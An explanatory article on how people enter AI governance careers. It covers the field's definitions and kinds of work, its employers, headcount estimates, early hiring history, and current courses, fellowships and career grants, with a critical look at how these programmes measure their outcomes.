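# Career routes into AI governance

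## AI governance work and who employs people to do it

AI governance is the study and making of the rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. The work includes researching what laws should require, drafting those laws, setting safety rules at companies that build AI systems, and checking that organisations such as insurers and hospitals use AI tools lawfully. The occupation is young, no single degree leads into it, and it requires no licence. The people who do it trained as lawyers, political scientists, computer scientists, civil servants or privacy officers.

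Much of the vocabulary of AI governance comes from Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that started at Yale in 2016, later moved to Oxford and is now based in London. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) gives two definitions of governance. The descriptive definition covers the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative definition covers only a good set of such processes, usually meaning one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Specialist institutes tend to use the normative sense when hiring. In its *Research Fellow* advertisement, for instance, GovAI asks for proven research ability and "a strong commitment to positively shaping the lasting impacts of AI".

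A year after the slides, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) defined the subject more narrowly, as how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems. By "advanced" Dafoe meant substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than the systems of 2020. The ordinary chatbots of 2026 meet that definition, so it now covers products already in use. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), an introductory chapter for an Oxford handbook, used a broader definition that included the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, as well as the policy and research efforts to make it go well.

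### Three kinds of work under one name

Job adverts use the phrase "AI governance" for work that differs a good deal in content and in the people it suits.

Dafoe had in mind research and policy work on advanced AI. People in this field study how the most capable systems might affect security, the economy or human control over events, and what governments and companies should do in advance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, divides the research into studies that clarify the problem (such as what history suggests about managing a dangerous technology), studies that identify the available levers, and concrete policy proposals. The review begins with the complaint that people inside and outside the field lack a clear picture of its research programmes.

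Responsible AI, which many companies call AI ethics, is work on the fairness, privacy, safety and accountability of particular products. A responsible-AI analyst might test whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than men with the same record. People in this field have not always got on with those who focus on the risk of human extinction. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, a news story from August 2026, describes critics who worry about bias, the treatment of the workers who train AI models and the concentration of corporate power, and who regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The story also reports that the two groups are drawing closer because both are alarmed by the speed of AI development.

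Compliance is the work of meeting existing laws and standards, above all the European Union's AI Act. It happens mostly in businesses that buy or adapt AI and would not describe themselves as AI companies. For its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Of these, 77% worked for organisations that were doing what they called AI governance. About half of the people responsible for it worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The sample probably over-represents firms that take governance seriously, because the respondents were answering an association's annual governance survey.

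The different kinds of AI governance work overlap. A policy team at a large AI company may both decide which dangerous abilities to test a model for and answer a regulator's questions about the EU AI Act. The distinction still matters for someone choosing a career, because papers on international treaties will carry little weight at a bank's privacy office, as will a privacy certificate at a research institute.

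### Five kinds of employer

Research institutes and think tanks (non-profits that research policy and advise decision-makers) do most of the published work on advanced AI. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, reported that the research organisations GovAI and Rethink Priorities were looking for people to run projects on the governance of AI companies and on compute governance, which uses controls over chips and computing power to steer AI development. A typical task is to judge whether a policy that sounds sensible would do more good than harm, then specify which officials or company staff would have to do what to carry it out. Clarke thought few people could do both. Think tanks also wanted people who would spend much of their time persuading officials and companies to move towards an agreed position.

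Governments employ people to write and enforce the rules. In its guide *The US AI policy landscape*, the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours directs job-seekers to the White House, certain federal agencies, Congress and the larger states. An aide to a member of Congress might read a draft bill on AI testing, collect objections from agencies and companies, and advise the member on which amendments to support. Outside the United States, the main specialist employers include the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.

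AI companies need people to write their internal rules and speak to governments. 80,000 Hours describes policy staff who model threats, draft and evaluate measures to reduce them, and build agreement inside the company on practices such as strong information security. One task is arranging for outside evaluators to test a new model for dangerous behaviour before release, and deciding what the company will do if they find any.

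Universities employ researchers who may also teach. Their projects include surveys of what the public wants from AI regulation and legal studies of whether a proposed rule would be feasible. The advisers at 80,000 Hours would welcome a tenured professor who switched to the subject, but they are lukewarm about universities for beginners. They warn that academic incentives often pull researchers away from the most useful questions, and suggest that newcomers go only where a particular programme and mentors will support the work.

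The remaining employers are firms of every other kind, from banks to telephone companies, and nearly all of their AI governance work is compliance. The usual task is an AI risk impact assessment. Before a firm adopts a tool, someone works through a list of questions about the data the tool uses, the mistakes it could make and the people those mistakes would affect. The IAPP found that firms commonly create these assessments by adding AI questions to the privacy paperwork they already have.

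Technical knowledge is useful to nearly all of these employers. *Technical governance*, from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes people with quantitative backgrounds as badly undersupplied in policy work and adds that even modest technical credentials often count for a lot there. 80,000 Hours also treats work for advocacy groups and work for independent auditors of AI systems as separate categories. It knew of few openings in either when it wrote its general career review, soon after ChatGPT's release.

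### Courses, fellowships and junior posts

Outsiders who want a career in AI governance must get past four things that sound alike, and confusing them leads people to misjudge how close they are to a job.

Courses in AI governance usually run part-time over several weeks, and they don't pay participants or guarantee them work afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* recommends one called AGI safety fundamentals, which lets students choose between a governance track and a track on the technical problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

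A research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term position, usually lasting about three months, in which the fellow does a supervised project at an institute. GovAI runs the best-known one. Its 2027 summer fellows will work in London from 7 June to 27 August, and applications closed on 22 November 2026, more than six months before the start. Fellows finish with a piece of research and colleagues who can vouch for it, but the fellowship does not include a job afterwards.

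A placement fellowship usually lasts one or two years and puts the fellow inside an office such as a government department, a legislator's staff or a think tank. An outside body pays the fellow, so the host office does not have to budget for the position. The fellow does the office's ordinary work, experience that later employers in government want to see.

A junior post is a salaried job open to people with little or no earlier work in the field. It is the scarcest of the four, which is much of the reason AI governance is hard to enter.

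Job titles don't reliably show whether a post is a fellowship or a staff job. GovAI's advertised "Research Fellow" post is a staff research job, not a research fellowship or a junior role. The contract lasts two years and may be renewed, and successful applicants must already have shown that they can produce research that matters. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory updated in November 2026, avoids this confusion by listing only schemes that are free to participants and have a defined cohort, curriculum or mentorship structure, which excludes ordinary vacancies.

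Dafoe argued in 2020 that most of the value of governance research lies outside the written product, which is why a research institute might spend scarce staff time supervising people for three months and then let them go. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value comes from other things, including screening, training, credentialing and placing junior researchers. He called this the field-building model of research, and field-building has since become the general term for funding and running programmes that increase the number of people able to work in a field. The 80% figure is one founder's intuition rather than a calculation, but it explains a good deal about where the money went.

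Two measures help in comparing such programmes. The acceptance rate is places offered divided by applications received. One person may apply several times, so a rate of 2% does not mean that 98% of the people who wanted a place never got one. The onward placement rate is the share of former participants who hold a longer-term job in the field after a set time. It is of little use unless the organisers state that time and include people who did not reply in the total.

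### How many people do this work

The most cited headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who published them on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism. That movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its members and donors funded and staffed much early AI governance work. McAleese counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. He splits AI safety into technical work on AI systems and non-technical work, which includes policy, governance research, advocacy, forecasting and some grant-making. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 100 non-technical FTEs, rounded from a table total of 86 with a range of 41 to 203. He warned that this estimate was less reliable than his technical one because non-technical research is harder to define.

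In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) updated the count to 489 FTEs at 45 organisations. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited each one's website himself. He estimated each organisation's FTEs by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and recent publications and guessing what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety. He described the final step as an intuitive guess.

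The count rose more than fivefold in three years, but the rise looks less dramatic when the organisations on his 2025 list are sorted by whether they appeared in 2022 and by the founding dates he gives.

| Organisations | Number in 2025 | FTEs, 2022 count | FTEs, 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 12 | 76 | 166 |
| Founded by 2021 but missing from the 2022 list | 10 | – | 107 |
| Founded in 2022 or later | 23 | – | 216 |
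| Unnamed others | – | 10 | – |
| Total | 45 | 86 | 489 |

The ten organisations in the second row, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, already existed when McAleese made his first count, and some of their 107 FTEs are people he missed then. The first row also mixes growth with a change of method. GovAI went from 10 to 40 FTEs, which is mostly real expansion, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge went from 4 to 25, and a member of its staff commented that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. The clearest growth is in the third row, where three new government bodies (the European AI Office, the UK institute and its American counterpart) account for 85 FTEs. Advocacy, where 80,000 Hours had seen few openings, had 79 FTEs at nine organisations.

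McAleese's appendix compares his old dataset and model with the new ones, but only for technical staff. The old model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22% fewer than the 620 in the new dataset. In reply to comments, he explained that the new model assumes every organisation has had its 2025 headcount since it was founded, so it counts 40 people at GovAI in 2018. His graphs are therefore very weak evidence of the field's size in earlier years, and the growth rate of roughly 30% a year that he later attached to the non-technical graph has the same problem.

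Commenters mainly objected that the list was too short. One, from a Berkeley research group, said that McAleese had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many Chinese groups were absent. Another thought dozens of organisations doing at least some relevant work were missing. A third asked why McAleese had included Google DeepMind but not other leading AI companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. McAleese accepted much of this and revised the post, but the revised total of 49 organisations and 500 FTEs does little to answer the objection that dozens were missing. The advisers at 80,000 Hours also think his combined total of 1,100 for technical and non-technical work is too low. They estimate that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, but do not say how many of those work on governance.

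Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for 2026. The closest estimate is in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), which roughly estimated the safety staff of the generative AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. It covers only safety staff at these companies and leaves out governments and think tanks.

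No single figure gives the size of the field. All of these counts concern work on the risks of advanced AI. They miss most of the responsible-AI teams inside technology companies. They also miss the compliance staff of ordinary firms, who may well outnumber everyone on McAleese's list. The IAPP's 77% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't show how many people do the work.

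## Getting in between 2016 and 2021, when few posts existed

In 2016, people who wanted to research the governance of advanced AI had almost nowhere to apply. GovAI dates its founding to that year, at Yale, but its early budget was that of one professor's research project. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Yale two sums totalling $299,320 for work on the global politics of advanced AI by Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science. The money paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, and for Dafoe to do part of the research in Oxford over the following year.

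His host there was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a university research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. In the last quarter of 2017, FHI launched a Governance of AI Program with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program began to call itself the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. According to GovAI's annual report for 2018, the core team that year was five full-time researchers, with affiliates at places such as Yale and ETH Zurich.

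People got in largely by making themselves known. At the end of 2017, FHI was advertising an internship in AI policy and governance, but it also invited researchers and administrators to write in if no current opening suited them. Carrick Flynn, who did most of FHI's recruiting at the time, recalled in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that about two years earlier he had flown from the United States at four days' notice to take a three-week contract as an office manager. By 2017 he was managing FHI's AI strategy programme. He added that he'd had a strong CV and that his case was probably not typical. Someone who read his draft also warned against encouraging highly qualified people to take junior office jobs in the hope of moving straight into research, because this could make for an unhealthy institute.

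### Brundage's career guide

In June 2017, 80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. Brundage had worked on energy policy in Washington, had recently joined FHI, and was still finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. He told readers to aim for one of four roles: research on AI policy, a job putting policy into practice in a government or company, advocacy, or recruiting people into the field. He ranked research first for people with research experience because there were few good proposals to advocate or carry out. He expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially important for years.

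Brundage separated short-term policy, on matters such as liability for driverless cars and biased algorithms, from long-term policy on AI far more advanced than anything in 2017. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned highly capable future systems. For the short-term questions he could point readers to think tanks, consulting firms, technology companies, trade associations and any number of universities. For long-term research he gave what he called a "nearly comprehensive" list, and it has eight entries:

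- GovAI
- two Cambridge centres, listed together: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence
- the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, and Google's research project Google Brain
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank
- the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with an AI programme
- Harvard's Belfer Center, which had recently started an AI initiative

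The page uses a name that GovAI adopted in 2018, so 80,000 Hours has edited it since 2017, and the original list may have differed slightly. Even eight overstates the number of options, because Brundage confidently recommended DeepMind and OpenAI only for certain teams, such as safety and policy. He could not say where in government a person should go to do long-term research, but offered a few American defence and science offices as possibilities.

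In *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, an interview that 80,000 Hours released with the guide, Wiblin (2017) said that he fairly often met very smart people who wanted to work on the subject but could find few groups that were hiring. Brundage advised them to search widely and, if they could not get the right job at once, to work in a neighbouring field such as general technology policy. When Wiblin asked whether there was a vacancy he wished someone would fill, Brundage named a policy researcher's post at DeepMind. He expected competition to ease over time. Three years earlier, some graduate students had avoided technical AI safety because they feared there would be no jobs in it, but by 2017 top laboratories were recruiting for it.

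Much of Brundage's other advice was about meeting people. He told readers to attend AI conferences, visit institutes, and ask about unadvertised posts. Contacts mattered for learning the subject too, since much of the thinking was unpublished and some of it was in Google Docs that only insiders could read. He also favoured a graduate degree, partly because universities often tie posts and pay grades to degrees. This meant FHI could not always hire on demonstrated skill alone, though its researchers would have liked to.

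### Flynn's bottleneck argument

Three months later, Flynn gave a more discouraging account of why there were so few jobs. He wrote for members of the effective altruism movement who already wanted to work on AI policy, and stressed that the views were his own, not FHI's.

Flynn started from the view that nobody yet knew what a good strategy for advanced AI would be. The questions included how to prevent an arms race, how openly researchers should publish, and whether it would be better for one actor or several to end up with the most advanced systems. Flynn called these questions entangled and under-defined. An economist or lawyer with ordinary training could not simply answer one, because nobody had settled what the terms meant or what would count as an answer.

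Somebody therefore had to turn the vague questions into ones that other researchers could work on. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for this in the post and gave Bostrom as the model of a person who does it well. The clearest example in the post comes from Ben Garfinkel, who later became GovAI's director. Garfinkel asked which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something unlike either extreme was more likely. Several well-known writers had argued for different pictures of the future and had struggled to explain to one another what they meant, and key terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence)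 were still vague.

A good classification of scenarios would let people say that a policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C. It would help them assess strict liability for AI accidents, which Flynn listed among the policies nobody could yet judge. If AI improves slowly, courts and insurers can learn from small accidents and adjust the rules. If it improves suddenly, the first serious accident might cost more than any company could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit would do much less good. A lawyer can do useful work on liability once someone has specified which case is under discussion.

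Flynn thought very few people could do that first job, and he had tried it himself and failed. He regarded it as a separate aptitude, and believed the only good sign of it was having already done the work well. This made recruitment very hard, because an institute could not identify promising beginners by their degrees or general ability.

From this Flynn concluded that most practical policy work had to wait. Recently passed laws are hard to reverse, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop, so bad early advice could do lasting damage. He was so unsure of the right direction that he took seriously tentative arguments that openness and competition law might be harmful in this field and that greater corporate concentration might be good. He thought only three recommendations to governments were safe: funding safety research, committing to use AI for the common good, and avoiding arms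 races. He tentatively added a fourth, international research projects in neutral countries.

As a result, a large majority of job-seekers, including extremely talented people, could not yet contribute directly. Flynn told them to build careers elsewhere, above all in positions of influence in the US federal government, and to stay in touch with the effective altruism community, because the field might need many people at short notice once researchers had worked out a direction. He made exceptions for anyone with a record of disentanglement research and for certain specialists, such as experts on Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting or law, and urged them to write to FHI at once.

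Flynn also described a smaller bottleneck, a shortage of operations staff (the managers and administrators who run an institute). Without them, it was hard to build research groups even when good researchers were available. FHI alone had four such posts to fill within months, some of them junior, and needed a temporary junior person immediately. Flynn recommended the junior posts to recent graduates who wanted a few years to get to know the field before choosing a graduate programme.

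Later evidence supports him on operations. In its 2018 report, GovAI described a stream of applications from around the world and said it was working with FHI's operations team to expand its capacity to hire. Money was not an obvious obstacle, since Open Philanthropy had recently awarded FHI £13.3 million. GovAI had just hired two project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung (1.5 full-time equivalents in total), and expected them to make growth possible. Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy by 2021, so a project management job could lead to a senior policy role.

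### Whether policy work waited

Commenters on the EA Forum objected to the idea that the thinking had to come first. One, who had experience of the medical establishment, argued that people understand complex organisations by working in them, not by theorising from outside. If ten smart effective altruists drew up hypotheses about medicine, the commenter wrote, someone with years in the profession could refute them in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are at least as complicated. On this view, a job in a ministry teaches people which questions matter, whereas Flynn saw it mainly as a place to prepare until the answers arrived. The commenter acknowledged that the career advice for most readers is much the same either way. The two disagreed mainly about whom an institute like FHI should hire. The commenter seems to have had the better case there, although Flynn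 did include people with high-level policy experience among the specialists he wanted.

Another commenter, who claimed an inside view of Washington, argued that waiting also had drawbacks. Think tanks there were already hiring for AI programmes, and China had published a national AI strategy. If the people most worried about advanced AI offered no advice, officials would get it from others, and whoever helped early would have more influence later.

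Others complained that the post put people off. One reader had searched the FHI website for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three worked examples. Another suggested finding talent without relying on past achievements, by setting a one- or two-page essay question and grading the answers. GovAI now does something similar for its fellowships. Selection for its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, a three-month research post in Washington, includes a reasoning assessment and a paid work test, and there are no strict degree requirements. This is only weak evidence against Flynn's belief that nobody could spot talent for disentanglement in advance, because GovAI selects fellows for clear reasoning and writing in general, and a fellow can do useful work on a well-defined question.

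Flynn's post is now labeled "No longer endorsed" without explanation, so it is unclear which parts he no longer agrees with. He didn't strictly follow the waiting strategy in his own later career. By 2020 he was working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank founded in 2019, where he co-wrote a brief on whether having more data gives a country an advantage in military AI.

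GovAI didn't wait to engage with governments either. In 2018, Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. In 2019, according to GovAI's report for that year, its researcher Jeffrey Ding testified to the US Congress about AI in China, and the institute led a joint submission to the US government on technical standards for AI. In 2020, GovAI sent the European Commission recommendations on its White Paper on AI, a forerunner of the EU AI Act. These proposals were narrower than the grand strategy Flynn had in mind, but they were concrete and went well beyond his three safe recommendations.

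The strategic questions remained about as unclear as before. In January 2020, a questioner in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA* (O'Keefe, 2020) asked O'Keefe what he would tell the US President if he had a couple of hours to discuss AI safety, mentioning a recent claim that the AI safety community had no actionable advice to give. O'Keefe replied that he had not thought about it much because he was focusing on research and on influencing industry. His one suggestion was to exempt companies that cooperate on safety from competition law.

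In July 2021 the head of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy published a fuller assessment, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, based partly on hundreds of hours of discussion with other experienced people in the field. They agreed on very little, including which policy goals would do more good than harm and whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The grant-maker suspected that agreement had declined over the previous few years, perhaps because the field had more experienced people. Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance projects to fund, partly because it was unclear which goals to pursue and partly because few people both shared its outlook and had the right skills.

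Flynn was right that the questions were very hard, but wrong to expect policy work to depend on answering them. Practical work grew without the clearer strategy that he had predicted would "open up the floodgates" for it. It is harder to judge whether those who went ahead were wise to do so, because nobody can yet compare the harm from premature advice with the influence the field would have lost by keeping quiet.

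### The "top 30" and the first junior places

80,000 Hours wrote, in a career profile it was still using in late 2021, that until recently it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of roughly the top 30 people in it.

The profile appeared on the EA Forum on 9 November 2021 but mentions that GovAI was hiring as of December that year, so it was updated after posting. The remark about the top 30 is probably older. The profile also refers to "only a handful" of researchers working on strategy or on policy with a long-term view, but GovAI alone had nine core researchers in 2020. The remark fits the period from about 2017 to 2019 better, when Brundage could list eight places to do long-term research and GovAI had between five and seven researchers. The figure of 30 has no calculation behind it and is best read as an adviser's impression of how many people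 the existing institutes had room for.

The advisers at 80,000 Hours attributed the difficulty to a lack of mentors and open positions. They saw more room outside research, and guessed that policy jobs could absorb hundreds of people. They noted that some leading organisations had recently begun to take on junior and mid-career people as research assistants, analysts and fellows.

O'Keefe, an early example, interned at GovAI in the summer of 2018 as a Harvard law student, graduated in May 2019, and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. He had also led effective altruism groups at Harvard, so he was well connected before he applied for anything. In 2018, FHI also opened two more routes into the field by announcing a Research Scholars Program and a set of doctoral scholarships.

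GovAI's fellowship, which began in the summer of 2019, turned this sort of opportunity into a regular programme. That year it drew more than 250 applications for five places, an acceptance rate of about 2%. In 2020 GovAI took seven fellows and reported a rate of around 5%, which implies about 140 applications, so the odds improved mostly because there were fewer applications. The fellowship admitted 12 people in its first two years and now admits more than 100 a year.

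The fellowships had little effect on the number of permanent research jobs, which rose by about two a year at GovAI. In its review of 2021, GovAI said that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility in hiring and fundraising. It had raised $3.8 million for the coming years and was advertising for staff researchers. Garfinkel, by then acting director, wrote that many people in the field had retrained, moved across the world, dropped promising projects or left better-paid careers to enter it.

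## Courses, workshops and career grants

In 2017 Brundage advised newcomers to learn the subject by getting to know people in the field. Outsiders can now start with a free course. Several organisations run part-time programmes that fit around a job or a degree, which people use to find out whether they like the subject before competing for a full-time fellowship. Such programmes are common in American policy generally. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Short-term policy programs* (2025) lists seminars and workshops that typically last between two days and six weeks and are often free.

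Some programmes suit people who have never worked in policy. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, runs an online course called *Frontier AI Governance*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that helps people with technical knowledge enter public service, runs the three-day *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* and a nine-month Career Accelerator. GovAI's Policy Program and the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, mainly take people who already work in policy.

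| Programme (latest round) | Time | Place | Who can apply | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, governance course | About 40 hours, over six days or six weeks | Online | Anyone | Free |
| Horizon Institute, workshop | Three days | Washington | Anyone interested in US federal AI policy | Travel and accommodation paid |
| Horizon Institute, Career Accelerator | Nine months, usually under two hours a week after the training | Online | Mostly people who can already work in the US | Grants of up to $100,000 |
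| GovAI, Policy Program | 12 weeks, five hours a week | Washington or online | Staff of the US government and think tanks | Free |
| Foundation for American Innovation, fellowship | Eight weeks, two to three hours a week, plus a weekend retreat | Washington | Mainly conservative policy professionals | Free, with a $1,500 stipend |

### Programmes for people outside policy

BlueDot Impact began in Cambridge in August 2022, according to its *Who we are*, and says its courses on AI and biosecurity have more than 10,000 alumni. The governance course has six units. For each one, participants spend four or five hours on readings and exercises, then join a two-hour online discussion in a small group led by a Teaching Fellow who works in AI governance. Most of the examples come from the United States, with some from Britain, the EU and China. Participants have to write, defend their views and revise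 them, and at the end they use a "course roadmap" to choose what to do next. BlueDot warns applicants that the course does not teach corporate compliance, so it is a poor choice for someone who wants to run AI risk assessments at a bank.

BlueDot rejects more than half of applications to AGI Strategy, the 25-hour introduction that most people take first, according to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*. The readings are free online, so rejected applicants can still learn the content, but they miss the discussions, one-to-one advice and alumni network. Newcomers with no contacts probably need those more than the readings, since a Teaching Fellow may be the first person they meet who does this work for a living. The course is less useful as a credential, because thousands of people have taken a BlueDot course and, after 40 hours, nobody has supervised a participant's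 research closely enough to write a strong reference.

The Horizon workshop is much shorter and more sociable. From 21 to 23 August 2026, participants heard from and questioned officials, congressional staff and think-tank researchers about topics such as export controls, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on jobs. Between sessions they could meet hiring managers and hear about open jobs. The first application took about 15 minutes, and some applicants then had a short interview. Horizon does not require policy experience, and past participants include engineers, doctoral students, soldiers, lawyers and analysts from trading firms.

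Nearly 90% of the 42 people who attended the Horizon Institute's three-day workshop in 2025 told the institute that they were more excited about a policy career afterwards. This figure measures enthusiasm among people who were already interested enough to attend. Horizon wants the workshop to help people decide whether to pursue such a career at all, so anyone who left less keen may also have benefited.

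Horizon's Career Accelerator is most useful to people who lack contacts. According to *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator*, each participant gets a mentor who works in policy, help with applications, news of unadvertised jobs, and introductions to hiring managers. The most demanding part is an optional training period, which takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks and covers topics such as how Congress works and how to network in Washington. Applicants send a CV and short written answers, and the stronger ones may go on to an interview, a paid work test and reference checks.

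Horizon's Accelerator has no minimum requirements for education or experience, but it is hard to get into. Horizon planned for about 150 applications and 15 places in the first cohort, in 2025, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* (2026), an advert for someone to run the scheme. Nearly 350 people applied and 28 (8%) were admitted. Horizon took about 45 people into the second cohort but deferred other strong candidates because it lacked capacity. It cannot sponsor visas, so the Accelerator is of little use to most people outside the United States.

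### Programmes for people already in policy

GovAI tried out a remote, part-time Policy Program in 2023 and ran an improved version in 2025, with twelve weeks of guided reading, workshops and seminars. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 16 people completed it and that 90% of those who answered a survey would strongly recommend it. If GovAI surveyed only those 16 people, probably ten replied and nine of them said they would.

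GovAI aimed the autumn 2026 round of its Policy Program at staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each week, participants did three hours of reading and attended a two-hour evening session, either at GovAI's Washington office or online. They covered how companies build general-purpose AI, the chips and energy it needs, and what federal and state legislators have proposed to do about it. Applicants had to answer two verbal reasoning questions and record a video of about seven minutes explaining their interest, and those who passed had a half-hour interview (GovAI, 2026). To put the programme on a CV, participants must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short memo or opinion article and pass an oral exam.

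The programme is open only to people who already have some role in policy, but that includes interns and temporary fellows in government. GovAI chooses people at a range of seniority levels, so a student with a congressional internship could spend evenings with more senior officials who also want to work on AI.

FAI's fellowship is also for people already established in Washington, but they need to be on the political right. Until the summer of 2026, FAI called it the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. The winter 2027 round has the same format and nearly the same list of topics, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" throughout. About 20 fellows meet weekly over lunch or dinner to discuss chips and competition with China, energy, jobs, national security and the effects of AI on children. Each writes a two-page policy memo, or does an equivalent project, with a mentor's help. Fellows need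 no technical background, and FAI will consider exceptional recent graduates.

The Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* lists 38 current and former fellows with their jobs, and 15 of them work for members or committees of Congress. This is not a placement record, because the list does not show who held their job before the fellowship. Many probably did, since FAI recruits policy professionals. The fellowship offers a congressional aide newly assigned to AI some knowledge of the subject and allies to call.

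### Career grants

Changing careers often means several months without a normal salary, and some organisations now fund this time. Participants in the Accelerator can ask Horizon for help with the costs of an unpaid or low-paid policy role, a course, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. The maximum is $100,000, but typical grants have been far smaller. By January 2026 Horizon had committed about $400,000 and approved more than 15 grants in the first cohort alone, so the average was at most about $25,000. In 2025, when the maximum was $50,000, Horizon would not pay for university tuition, laptops, or work for lobbying groups and campaigns.

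BlueDot Impact has two grant schemes for individuals, both of which cover biosecurity as well as AI. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 1,359 Rapid Grants totalling $4.3 million and 84 Career Transition Grants totalling $5.3 million. The average Rapid Grant is about $3,200, enough to run an event or do a small project. The average Career Transition Grant is about $63,000, which could support someone for most of a year.

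BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* describes earlier work on AI safety or biosecurity as the most useful evidence for a transition grant application, although strong work on a comparable subject can count too. This favours people who are already partly in the field. Someone without such work could apply for a Rapid Grant first and use the result as a sample. As of 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* instead asked applicants to explain in some detail how the proposed activity could lead to a career reducing global catastrophic risks, and accepted that the plan might well fail.

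BlueDot applicants need only show that a grant would let them start sooner, work full-time or take a more ambitious path, not that they couldn't change careers without it. The rule is sensible for a funder that wants to act quickly, but it means that some recipients would have entered the field anyway, as would some people who take courses.

### What happened to BlueDot's 2022 participants

The most detailed outcome study of these programmes is BlueDot Impact's own *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in June 2024. It covers a technical course on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), not the governance course, so it is only an indirect guide to governance careers. Entry to the 2022 course was much easier than it is today. According to the study, 342 of 450 applicants (76%) received offers.

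BlueDot estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It surveyed alumni in January 2024 and also looked each person up online, checking LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts. It concluded that 123 of the 342 (36%, though BlueDot prints 37%) were now working roughly full-time on AI safety. Subtracting the original 18 leaves 105 newcomers.

Of the 105 people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans for getting in. BlueDot claims only that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. After comparing their applications with their later careers and survey answers, BlueDot judged that most of them would not be in the field without the course, but its conclusion credits the course with all 20.

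The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in all. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers, but £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be very cheap for a career change, if the course caused it.

### Why such figures cannot show that a course worked

People who apply for a course on AI safety are unusually interested in the subject. Many would have looked for work in it anyway, and they had a good chance of finding some between 2022 and 2024, when ChatGPT made the subject famous. Jamie Bernardi, who helped to run the 2022 course, wrote in 2024 that people sign up for any course because they already care about its topic, so the organisers can never know which later steps the course caused.

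Comparing participants with similar people who did not take the course would help show whether it made a difference. BlueDot made no offer to 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up online in the same way. If 30% of them had also been working on AI safety by 2024, the 36% would look unimpressive. A figure of 5% would have been good evidence for the course, though not proof, since BlueDot presumably turned down the weaker candidates.

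Hardly any programmes make this check. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 of them, including BlueDot and the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in government offices and think tanks. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Response rates matter because people who got the job they wanted may be more willing to respond. BlueDot's online search partly protected its count of 123 from this bias, but its judgement about the 20 relied partly on survey answers.

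BlueDot also says that in 2022 it could not tell who was attending the sessions or doing the readings, so its count of 123 may include people who accepted a place but hardly took part.

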